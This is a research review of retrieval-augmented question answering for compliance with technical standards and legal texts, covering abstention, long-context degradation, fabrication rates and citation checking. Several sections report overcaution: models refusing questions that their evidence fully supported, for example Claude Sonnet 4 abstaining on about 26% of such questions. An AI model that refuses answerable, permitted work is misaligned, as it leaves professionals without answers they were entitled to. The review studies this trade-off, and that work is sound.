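Here, related but insufficient text made models more likely to abstain, the reverse of the Gemma result, possibly because the models behaved differently without any text. Most of these models guessed or denied the premise when they had no text, so the retrieved pages could reveal what was missing. Gemini 1.5 Pro, by contrast, abstained on every question without any text.

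Letting a model judge its own context and search again undid some of the gain and raised accuracy on answerable questions only from 68.5% to 69.3%. An agent that keeps looking for a missing annex may therefore become more willing to answer without it.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Without retrieval, turning on extended reasoning significantly reduced correct abstentions for eight of the 13 models that allowed it, and increased them for none. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites earlier research in which training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average.

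*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) found that eight recent models differed widely in how often they abstained on multiple-choice science questions. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A high abstention rate may reflect general caution more than an ability to recognise that the correct answer is missing.

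### The cost of caution

Any method that makes a model abstain more can also make it decline questions it could have answered. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the text lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the cases with insufficient text and refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient text. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on about 26% of questions despite having enough evidence. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models given only irrelevant passages also refuse questions they could have answered correctly.

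Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measured both kinds of error on 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to choose the holding, or legal ruling, that the court cited it for. For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, making "none of these" the right choice.

| | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right one was there |
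|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Jev is a decision model, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. It made the fewest wrong choices but declined to answer more than a quarter of the questions that had a right answer. The three newer text-writing models in the table all did better than GPT-4o-mini, though Claude Haiku 5.5 did only slightly better. Demir tested inexpensive models with little or no reasoning, so the largest current models might do better.

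Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when another decision model, pplx-decider, agreed with it, and sending the rest to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation costs *k* times as much as an unnecessary review, the check is worthwhile when

9.4*k* + 12.7 < 18.4*k* + 3.0

which means when *k* is greater than about 1.1. In compliance work, a wrong answer will nearly always cost more than that. But two models that receive the same incomplete text can make the same mistake.

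## Does more source text than needed make answers worse?

Since a missing clause can reverse an answer, a company might stop selecting passages and give the model whole documents instead. Many standards now fit in a single prompt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepts a million tokens, or about 1,500 pages according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in its profile of the model, *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. The 701-page railway specification would fill less than half of that. At the listed price of $10 per million tokens, each question about it would cost almost $5, or about 50 cents with the discount for text that the provider has already processed. Ten passages of 1,000 characters each would cost about three cents.

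Besides costing more, extra text usually makes answers somewhat worse. For recent models the loss is often only a few percentage points, but it can be large for small models and very long inputs. The cause may be the length of the input, the distractors in it or the position of the evidence. Most experiments change more than one of these at once, so their results are hard to interpret.

### Length without distraction

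Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested the effect of context length separately from other factors. They took short problems (school maths, multiple-choice questions, programming and simple sums of variables from a list) and inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question. In a separate run, they asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word, to check that the models could still find this information.

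Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reproduced 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly when filler lengthened each one to 30,000 tokens. Its accuracy in answering the same problems was still 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

The essays used as filler might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, and then masked the filler to prevent the model from attending to it. With the mask, the model had the same information as in the short version, but with a longer gap between the facts and the question.

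| Accuracy | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral 7B, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School maths | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

When the researchers put the blank spaces before the facts, so that the facts came right before the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The distance between the facts and the question therefore isn't the only cause of the drop.

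Accuracy fell even though masked tokens receive no attention, so these results don't fit well with the common explanation that a model given many tokens has to divide its attention among all of them. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind gave that explanation in May 2025, as The Decoder reported, and it may still be part of the cause. Du and colleagues point instead to a bias that models acquire in training, which makes them better at handling some positions in the input than others.

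Larger models of the same period coped much better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost seven points on the maths problems, three on programming, one on multiple choice and none on the sums. Gemini 2.0 gained six points on maths and lost two to four on programming and multiple choice. (The published figures for Claude repeat one row for two different tasks, so at least one of them is probably wrong.)

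Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant evidence, then answers from a new prompt that contains only the copy and the question. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about a 32,000-token collection of documents rose less, from 68.4% to 72.4%.

The drawback of the remedy for standards is that the model selects text again when it copies out the evidence. If it fails to identify that paragraph C.2 cancels the noise test, it will leave that paragraph out, and the second prompt will look complete without it.

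### Text that resembles the evidence

A passage can be irrelevant without being distracting. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured the difference by giving a model one irrelevant passage and telling it to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer. For a question *q* and a passage *p*,

distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines | *q*, *p*)

A score of 0.9 means that the model has a 90% chance of answering from a passage that can't support an answer.

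The researchers then placed one such passage next to the passage with the right answer. Passages with scores above 0.8 lowered the accuracy of seven open models by 6 to 11 percentage points, while passages with scores below 0.2 lowered it by between half a point and about five points. Using a larger model did little to prevent the high-scoring passages from reducing accuracy, since even Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81.1% to 75.2%.

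One question was which film featured the song "On the Road Again". The right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor called it a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but a small model still gave that film as the answer. A note in a standard explaining what the previous edition required could cause the same kind of mistake.

Better search tools can make this problem worse. The irrelevant passages near the top of the results were the most distracting, and adding a reranker made those in the top few places even more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues suggest that a passage that search tools wrongly rank highly is also likely to mislead the model. Rerankers also move the right passage up, so this isn't a reason to avoid them, but the tenth passage in a good list may do more harm than a random page. The same passages tended to distract all seven models,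 so asking a second model to check the answer may not help much.

These tests used single paragraphs and models from 2024. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on whole documents such as reports, product manuals and court filings. It used 270 human-written questions, each with its answer in one document. The researchers added two or four documents on a similar topic, or the same number of random documents of about the same length. The added documents had 10 to 40 pages each, and the researchers checked that the similar ones didn't contain the answer.

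| Accuracy | Source alone | Two similar | Two random | Four similar | Four random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

Adding four similar documents increased the typical input from 35 pages to 123. GPT-5 mini's score fell by 5.6 points and Grok's by 6.2, both statistically significant, while Gemini's barely changed. Random documents hurt GPT-5 mini and Grok less than similar ones did, though the difference was clear only for GPT-5 mini. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers ran each test once and the similar documents contained slightly more text than the random ones.

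Irrelevant text can do harm even when it is short. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), which studies how such text affects a model's internal workings, varied its length from 1 to 300 tokens. The harm to the model's score for the right answer levelled off at about 50 tokens. Moving the irrelevant text elsewhere in the prompt made little difference, so its content mattered more than its position.

Filtering out similar text is risky in a set of standards, because the exception to a rule is often in a document on the same subject or in a neighbouring provision. Luo and colleagues deliberately chose similar documents that didn't help, and Ju and Lee used neighbouring provisions as distractors. But a filter strict enough to remove the clause on steam boilers might also remove a clause that the engineer needs.

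### Is the middle still a bad place?

The best-known finding about position comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023). Models of that time were most accurate when the evidence was near the start or end of a long input, and least accurate when it was in the middle. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that text a model uses poorly may still contain the answer, so the finding doesn't support some readers' conclusion that the middle is the best part to cut.

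Later tests found no single pattern in how position affects accuracy. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by the retrieval company Chroma, tested 18 models on finding a sentence hidden in a long text and found no notable difference across 11 positions. In another of its tests, the models had to copy a long run of repeated words with one odd word in it, and they placed the odd word most accurately when it came near the beginning.

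*Mixing Matters* (2026) compared models with different internal designs on questions about ten documents. All did better when the evidence came last, but they differed in how well they used evidence at the beginning. Changing the prompt's layout could affect this pattern as much as changing the type of model. The study was small and exploratory, but it is a good reason not to rely on a general rule about where to place evidence.

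A company can easily check this by moving the needed clause to different places in the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. The check matters most for systems such as RegulaRAG that put passages in the regulation's order, because annexes will then come last even if the model uses text in that position poorly.

### Selected passages against the full text

Chroma's hidden-sentence test also varied how closely the sentence resembled the question. With short inputs, the better models found the sentence even when the resemblance was weak. As the input grew, their performance fell faster for weak matches than for close ones.

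Loading all of Standard B may therefore not solve the noise-test problem. It guarantees that the model receives the exemption in paragraph C.2, but the model is more likely to overlook that paragraph in a long input because the paragraph barely resembles the question.

Chroma also added distractors, which are passages that resemble the answer but don't answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and the distractors included advice from a college professor and advice from a high school classmate. One distractor lowered performance and four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer inputs. Claude models tended to abstain when they were unsure, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Standards contain many such near-matches, such as the same test with different limits for indoor and outdoor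 equipment.

In a more realistic test, the researchers asked 306 questions about long chat histories. The models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with only the relevant parts. Reasoning before answering helped in both cases but did not close the gap. Claude models did worse with the full history partly because they declined to answer when they didn't need to. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates of two events, although it did.

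The selected parts came from labels that identified the evidence, with some corrections by hand, so they always contained what the model needed. The comparison therefore shows the value of perfect selection, whereas a real search sometimes misses a necessary clause that the full text would include. Chroma also has a commercial interest in showing that selection matters, though it published its code so that others can repeat the tests.

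### Fabrication in 35 open-weight models

Few tests measure whether extra text makes a model invent answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the largest, which covered 35 open-weight models and involved 4,264 runs and about 172 billion tokens.

In this method, software first fills a database with invented entities, their details and the relationships between them. It then turns the records into readable documents using templates, without a language model. A program can score answers against the database, so no human or model has to judge them. The models being tested can't have seen the documents in training, and new documents are easy to generate.

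The questions fall into three groups:

- some have answers in a single document;
- some require counting, adding or comparing facts from several documents;
- some have no answer, because they ask about an entity that appears nowhere or a detail that a document leaves out.

The fabrication rate is the error rate on the unanswerable questions. If no document mentions anyone called Smith, any specific answer about Smith's contract is fabricated. For a compliance system, the equivalent would be a question about a clause that doesn't exist.

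Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperature settings, which control how random the output is. The rates below are from the temperature at which each model fabricated least, so ordinary use would probably produce more fabrication.

| | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 35 | 26 | 11 |
| Lowest fabrication rate | 1.19% | 3.19% | 10.25% |
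| Models below 10% | 7 | 5 | 0 |

The lowest fabrication rates don't all come from the same model, so the almost ninefold rise between them doesn't measure how much any one model changed. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate at the first two lengths but wasn't tested at 200,000 tokens, where Qwen3 Next had the lowest. Qwen3 Next's own rate rose much less, and individual models behaved very differently.

| Fabrication rate | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
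|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.67% | 53.89% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | Not tested |

Of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 fabricated more with the longer input and seven fabricated less. The median fabrication rate across all 26 rose only from 26.5% to 30.1%. Roig mentions three of the seven exceptions and notes that they performed poorly overall. But GLM 4.7, whose rate fell by almost six points, was one of the more accurate models at 128,000 tokens. Its rate then more than quadrupled at 200,000, so a model that does well at one length may not do well at a longer one.

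Accuracy across all questions fell more consistently, with a median loss of 10.4 percentage points from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B lost the most, at 28.3 points, and only the very weak Llama 3.2 1B improved. At 200,000 tokens, a length it officially supports, GLM 4.6 scored 37.7%, less than the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored at 32,000.

Some of this loss comes from harder questions. Longer inputs contained more documents, so the model had to find more facts to give a total or a count. As inputs grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, the largest Qwen3 Coder model's score fell from about 93% to 61% on questions that combined documents, but only from about 93% to 82% on questions about one document.

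A model's ability to find facts poorly predicted whether it would invent them. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of single-document questions correctly, but Llama fabricated answers to 49.5% of the unanswerable questions and GLM to 3.4%. A company that tested only questions whose answers were in its standards would find the two models almost equally accurate.

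Roig also found that with long inputs, setting the temperature to zero, as is usually advised for factual work, made some models more likely to repeat themselves until they reached the output limit. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did so in 14% of its answers at a temperature of zero and 2% at a temperature of one.

The study has several limits as evidence about standards. Its documents were made from templates, so they probably resemble one another more than real ones do, and they don't have chains of clauses that modify each other. Longer inputs contained more documents, and therefore more entities that a model could confuse with a non-existent one, so the study can't separate the effect of length from that of distractors. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none are from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Inputs of every length contained the facts for every answerable question, so the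 study could measure the harm from extra text but not the benefit of supplying missing facts.

### When more passages help

Mereu, Carcangiu and colleagues (2026), in *Specializing LLMs to Low-Documented Domains with RAG*, tested whether extra text could help models answer questions about a software toolkit for extended reality (virtual and augmented reality). Two students wrote 101 questions while following beginners' courses, and three of the researchers wrote the reference answers. Five older models answered each question with between 0 and 12 retrieved documents, most of them short forum questions with their answers. GPT-4o scored the models' answers from 1 to 5.

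Across the five models, one or two documents made no significant difference. Four documents improved the scores significantly, and 12 produced the largest gain.

| | Significant improvement from | Best number of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3 documents | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 documents | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 documents | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | No clear best |
| Mistral 7B | None | No clear best |

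The two Llama models improved as the number of documents rose to nine, then lost a little of that gain as more were added. Du and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which performance also levelled off or fell as documents were added. Similarly, in the trial by Bolognesi and colleagues, about 40 linked passages did worse than a smaller selection. But the best number depends on the model and the collection, so nine isn't a useful general target.

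More documents also made the results more extreme. With 12 documents, most of the models received more of the highest and more of the lowest scores than with the other numbers of documents shown. On a question about whether there was an easy way to create a dialog (a kind of window that displays a message), GPT-4o mini scored 3 without any documents, 2 with one irrelevant post about audio software, and 1 with three or four irrelevant documents.

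This happened because 1,143 of the collection's 1,862 documents came from the forum of a single audio tool. A search that must return 12 documents will fill the list with the closest matches, even if nothing in the collection answers the question. Retrieving a fixed number of passages is therefore a poor rule. A minimum relevance score would have excluded some of the audio posts, but in a set of standards it could also exclude an exception such as C.2.

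### The leading models in late 2026

New models handle long inputs much better than those Du and colleagues tested, but most results still show some decline. In the GraphWalks test, a model has to trace paths through a long list of connections between points. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored 91.1 out of 100 with about 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Chroma points out that a longer list also creates a larger network to search, so the task itself becomes harder.

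Mythos 5 scored 97.5 with a million tokens on a simpler GraphWalks task, finding every point that leads directly to a given one. This is much like finding every clause that cites clause 7.2, so a leading model given the whole standard may be able to find such references itself. Real standards would be harder because they phrase references in many ways, while GraphWalks uses one format.

*GraphNIAH* (2026) tested two cheaper models on questions about real networks. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% with 200,000 tokens, 64% with 500,000 and 60% with 922,000. GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither model's change was statistically significant, but the test might have been too small to detect a moderate decline. The type of filler text had no obvious effect, but the fillers were unrelated material such as essays, computer code and Wikipedia text, not near-matches like those in Chroma's test.

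The task closest to compliance work is probably Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which tests reasoning over long, fragmented medical records for insurance and healthcare cases. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, at 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 41.7%. These scores show that a model can accept a long file and still fail to combine its contents correctly. Without results for shorter records, they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from length.

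Some older warnings are therefore out of date. Severe losses at 30,000 tokens affected small models but are not typical of current leading ones. Lower accuracy for material in the middle of the input is not a general rule either. However, similar text still caused errors in two of the three models that Luo and colleagues tested in 2026, and performance on demanding tasks still tends to fall as inputs approach a million tokens. No published test of fabrication in the leading models matches the scale of Roig's study, so it is unclear whether they avoid the sharp increases that some open models showed.

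### Working out the trade-off

Suppose a search finds all the needed evidence for a share *s* of questions. If the model's accuracy is *a* when the evidence is complete and *b* when it isn't, then

accuracy = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Retrieving more text should raise *s*, the share of questions for which the retrieved passages are complete, but it may lower *a*, the share of those questions that the model answers correctly. In an invented example, a small set of passages is complete for 60% of questions, and the model correctly answers 90% of those and 20% of the rest. A larger set is complete for 70% of questions, but the extra text lowers *a* to 80%.

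| | Small set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Incomplete evidence | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The better search exactly offsets the harm from the extra text. A company would think the system had improved if it looked only at recall, or worsened if it tested only with complete evidence.

If *b* stays the same, the larger set is worthwhile when

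*s*₂ > *s*₁ × (*a*₁ − *b*) / (*a*₂ − *b*)

where 1 marks the small set and 2 the larger one. With the same values of *a* and *b*, the required improvement depends on how good the search was to begin with.

| Small set complete for | Larger set must be complete for more than |
|---|---|
| 10% of questions | 11.7% |
| 60% of questions | 70% |
| 80% of questions | 93.3% |
| 90% of questions | 105%, which is impossible |

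More text is therefore probably worth including when the search usually misses something. On the hardest questions in Ju and Lee's test, RefWalk found every needed article only about one time in ten, so even a small increase in completeness would justify a fairly large loss elsewhere. For questions that one clause can answer, the search is already nearly complete, so extra text adds little.

The loss in *a* may also be smaller than in this example. With four similar documents, GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 70.7%. If *b* were 20%, raising the search's completeness from 60% to about 67% would be enough to make up for that loss.

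The formula leaves out two things that matter for compliance. First, extra text can also change *b*, for instance if distractors lead the model to guess when information is missing. Second, the formula counts an abstention and a confident wrong answer as equally bad. If longer input turned half of the abstentions into fabrications, overall accuracy would stay the same, but more engineers would follow rules that don't exist.

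A company can estimate all three quantities from its own questions. It can estimate *s* by running the search and checking the results against a list of needed clauses. It can measure how far *a* falls by supplying every needed clause, first alone and then with the usual surrounding text. It can estimate *b* by removing one needed clause, and it should record separately how often the model then abstains and how often it invents an answer.

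## How reliable are these systems in professional use, and how are answers checked?

Two studies come closer to daily work than the tests described so far. In one, railway engineers rated a system built for them, and in the other, researchers put legal questions to commercial products. In both, at least one answer in seven was badly wrong or contained a false claim, so professional users need a way to check the answers.

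### A system for railway engineers

NIER Engineering, an Italian company, worked with the University of Bologna on a system for three of Europe's train-control specifications, which the UNISIG consortium writes. These documents contain diagrams, cross-references and tables that run over several pages. Russo and colleagues report that the engineers wanted answers that combine information from distant paragraphs. The engineers also wanted full control of their data because confidentiality agreements cover many of their projects, so the system had to run on the company's own machines.

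The developers kept the text and tables but discarded every image, because small models could not yet handle images well when the project began in early 2024. The system therefore could not answer questions about diagrams.

Ten engineers wrote 68 test questions and rated candidate models' answers without knowing which model had written each one. Over two rounds, the winning model, Zephyr, received 36 ratings of "completely correct", 68 of "partially correct" and 32 of "completely wrong". Fifteen engineers then spent about a month writing 665 questions and answers to train it. Each question started from a single passage, so the training gave the model little practice at combining passages.

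Five users with no experience of generative AI tested three releases and rated each answer from 1 to 4. They could consult the specifications when in doubt.

| Rating | First release | Second release | Third release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (best) | 23% | 39% | 62% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 (worst) | 44% | 30% | 15% |
| Average | 2.2 | 2.69 | 3.21 |

The paper gives the first average as 1.25, but its percentages give about 2.2, so the first round of changes raised the average by about half a point, not by more than a full point. Counting the lowest rating as 0 instead of 1 would give roughly 1.25.

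For the second release, the developers added keyword search and told the model to reason step by step. For the third, they made each table a separate passage with its caption and a short overview written by hand, and replaced Zephyr with a newer model, Gemma 3 4B. Each release changed several things at once, so the ratings don't show which change helped most. The paper doesn't mention training Gemma on the engineers' questions, but the developers also used the passages behind those questions to compare search methods, and added keyword search because the combination did best.

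The second release handled short and medium tables well but long ones poorly. It also did well when the relevant passages were close together and worse when they were far apart or their connection was subtle. In the third release, most of the unacceptable answers came from questions that required inference from several scattered passages, and very long tables remained a problem. Russo and colleagues don't separately score questions that depend on cross-references, but cross-references cause trouble under these same conditions.

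The improvement is probably real, but the final figures may overstate it because the developers fixed problems that the testers had reported, and the same testers then judged the result. The system was also not compared with any other, because confidentiality ruled out commercial products.

### Legal research tools

Between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive had claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

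The researchers used 202 questions: 80 covered general legal research, 70 depended on the place or date (such as questions about overturned cases), 30 were about simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption for the tool to correct. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not later select the ones that produced bad answers. They graded the answers by hand. Another grader, working only from the written instructions, gave the same verdict on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

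An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no sources for its main claims.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | about 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | about 17% |
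| Average length in words | 219 | 350 | 175 |

Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate across all answers looks similar to Lexis+ AI's only because so many of its answers were incomplete. Westlaw's rate is high partly because its answers were longer, and one false claim was enough for an answer to fail.

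All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval, but they still made basic errors about legal authority. Westlaw, for example, stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. A compliance system could make a similar mistake by letting a manual override a statute.

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study covered only the company's smaller product, Ask Practical Law AI. That product searches articles by in-house lawyers instead of cases and statutes, so the company could reasonably have objected that this was a poor test of its legal research. Thomson Reuters granted access after the first results came out, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two tools.

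After the test, LexisNexis released a new version of its product, saying that "our promise is not perfection" but that all linked citations were free of hallucination. Magesh and colleagues argue that such claims hold only in the narrowest sense, because a link can lead to a real case that is irrelevant to the answer.

The 17% to 33% range is for 2024 products and may not apply to current ones. In the 2026 test by Virgolin and colleagues on the EU AI Act, GPT-5.5 with five retrieved excerpts met every criterion in 89% of its answers, although a single well-known law is an easier subject.

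### Does the cited clause exist?

The simplest check uses text patterns to extract every reference from the answer and looks each one up. In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a parser for EU financial rules that recognises the name of a law followed by an article, paragraph and point. The software has to match abbreviations to official numbers, and it can't resolve "Article 5" if the answer doesn't name the law.

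The lookup has three possible results:

- the index contains the clause, so the citation is real;
- the index contains the document but not the clause, so the model has probably invented the clause or taken its number from another edition;
- the index doesn't contain the document, so the software can't distinguish an invented standard from a genuine one that the company hasn't loaded.

In the third case, the system should warn the user and name the missing document. It should do the same when a retrieved passage cites a missing document, even if the answer doesn't mention that document. Without this warning, an engineer whose company lacks Standard B could take the noise-test requirement in clause 8.3 as final. The railway system would need a similar warning for references to diagrams.

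Rakhmasari and colleagues put errors into answers to create bad examples for training. These errors show what an existence check can and can't detect. The next step, a support check, compares each claim with the text of the clause it cites.

| Error | Example | Existence check | Support check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Article 731 of "Regulation (EU) No 9138/2039" | Catches it | Not needed |
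| Wrong law, same article number | Article 28(3) of a directive on investment funds | Misses it if the directive is in the index | Can catch it |
| Right law, wrong article | Another article of the same regulation | Misses it if that article exists | Can catch it |
| Invented rule without a citation | An exemption for branches with fewer than 50 employees | Misses it | Has no cited clause to compare |

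Citing the wrong document is an easy mistake to overlook in a set of standards, because so many of them have a clause 7.2.

### Scoring citations against an official answer

A parser can also score citations when the right answer is known. Rakhmasari and colleagues collected 2,138 questions that banks and other firms had asked two EU financial regulators, along with the official answers. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, in several ways and tested it on 100 new questions without retrieval. Three language models judged the answers, and the parser compared the cited provisions with those in the official answers. The table gives the parser's results as F1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

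| | Judges' score out of 5 | Citation F1 | Citations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.96 | 0.245 | Not given |
| Trained to imitate good answers | 2.28 | 0.181 | 5.1 |
| Trained to prefer good answers to bad ones | 2.09 | 0.229 | 1.6 |

The language models used as judges gave their highest scores to the model whose citations matched the official answers least. That model wrote longer answers with about three times as many references, and the judges apparently took the number of references as a sign of quality. In an earlier stage of the study, two of the judges agreed on citation quality hardly more than by chance. These results are a good reason not to rely on a language model's general impression of citations.

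Rakhmasari and colleagues recommend the second kind of training as the better compromise, but it also lowered citation F1. Only a version trained solely on answers that cited the wrong law did better than the untrained model. It scored 0.251, but the improvement is too small to mean much on 100 questions.

Rakhmasari and colleagues describe most of the extra citations as hallucinated, but the parser's score shows only that the official answer didn't include them, so some may have been real and relevant. An answer can also earn credit by repeating the question. One question asked whether Article 97(1)(b) of the EU's payment services directive applies to invoices paid from a credit line. One trained model answered "Yes" and restated the rest of the question as a fact, so it cited a correct article without giving any reasoning.

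This method needs an official answer, so it is useful for testing a system before release but not for checking answers to new questions. A high score can also hide a serious omission. Suppose the answer to the relief-valve question cites clauses 7.2 and 3.9 and the test method, but not the exception in clause 7.6. Its citation precision is 100%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is 0.86, yet the interval it gives is wrong.

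### Does the clause support the claim?

A support check splits the answer into separate claims and tests whether the clause cited for each one supports it. For example, it could catch an answer that gives an interval of 36 months and cites clause 7.2, which requires 24. A language model usually does this test and is sometimes wrong, particularly when a clause supports only part of a claim.

The railway system uses a cruder method. It withholds an answer if the average similarity between the answer's embedding and those of the retrieved passages is below 0.5. This can stop an answer on the wrong subject, but it is poor at catching wrong numbers, because "every 12 months" and "every 24 months" are likely to have very similar embeddings.

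Even a careful comparison of an answer with its source can miss a false claim if it covers too little of the source. Lexis+ AI stated that a Missouri law made it an offence to sleep on state-owned land without permission, and it cited a court decision that describes the law but also strikes it down. A program that compared the claim with only the description would mark the claim as supported.

Claims without citations are another problem. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw often repeated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that its database marks as bad law. Without the citation, readers are less likely to notice the error. A better design would also remove the claim, or at least flag every sentence that lacks a source. Tying each claim to a rule, as RefWalk does, makes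 such sentences easier to find.

### An exception that the answer doesn't cite

The relief-valve answer would pass all these checks. Its three citations are real, each cited clause supports the claim attached to it, and no cited document is missing from the index. The checks miss clause 7.6 because they start from what the answer cites.

If the company has recorded cross-references in both directions, the software could also list, for each cited clause, all the clauses that refer to it but were not in the context. The list for clause 7.2 would include clause 7.6.

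This check has limits too. Hundreds of clauses may refer to a common definition, which would produce a list too long to read. The check would also miss an exception that names no clause, such as "All test intervals are halved for equipment exposed to the weather." Neither Russo and colleagues nor Magesh and colleagues measured how often the systems they tested omitted an exception.

### What an expert reviewer needs

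A reviewer who knows the standard well may remember clause 7.6, but one who sees only the answer and the retrieved passages has no more information than the model had. The railway system shows the passages beside each answer and lets the engineer download the source file, which makes the surrounding clauses easy to read. Review still takes time, especially for long answers, because the reviewer has to check every claim and citation separately.

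In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) propose a way to organise this work for medical devices. Manufacturers have to keep a record of hazards, safety measures and test results, and update it whenever a device changes. In the proposed system, a language model drafts each entry, and the software stores the draft with its evidence, its assumptions and any warnings. An expert then accepts, rejects or edits it and records the reason. Applied to the relief valve, an entry might look like this:

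| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Test the valve every 24 months |
| Evidence | Clause 7.2, current edition |
| Assumption | No other clause changes the interval |
| Warning | Clause 7.6 refers to 7.2 but was not in the context |
| Reviewer's decision | Change the interval to 12 months |
| Reason | The receiver is outdoors, so 7.6 applies |
| Later changes | Review again if 7.2 or 7.6 changes |

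The paper's example is an infusion pump, which delivers fluids or drugs to a patient. If a software update changed how soon the alarm sounds when the line is blocked, the system would retrieve the requirements, earlier hazard analyses, test results and complaints about the alarm. It might then suggest that a delayed alarm could leave a patient with too little of a drug, and the expert would decide whether the existing entry covers that risk.

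Such a record shows who approved a statement and on what evidence. The model can still omit the assumption that matters, and Gangopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic checks "cannot prove correctness".

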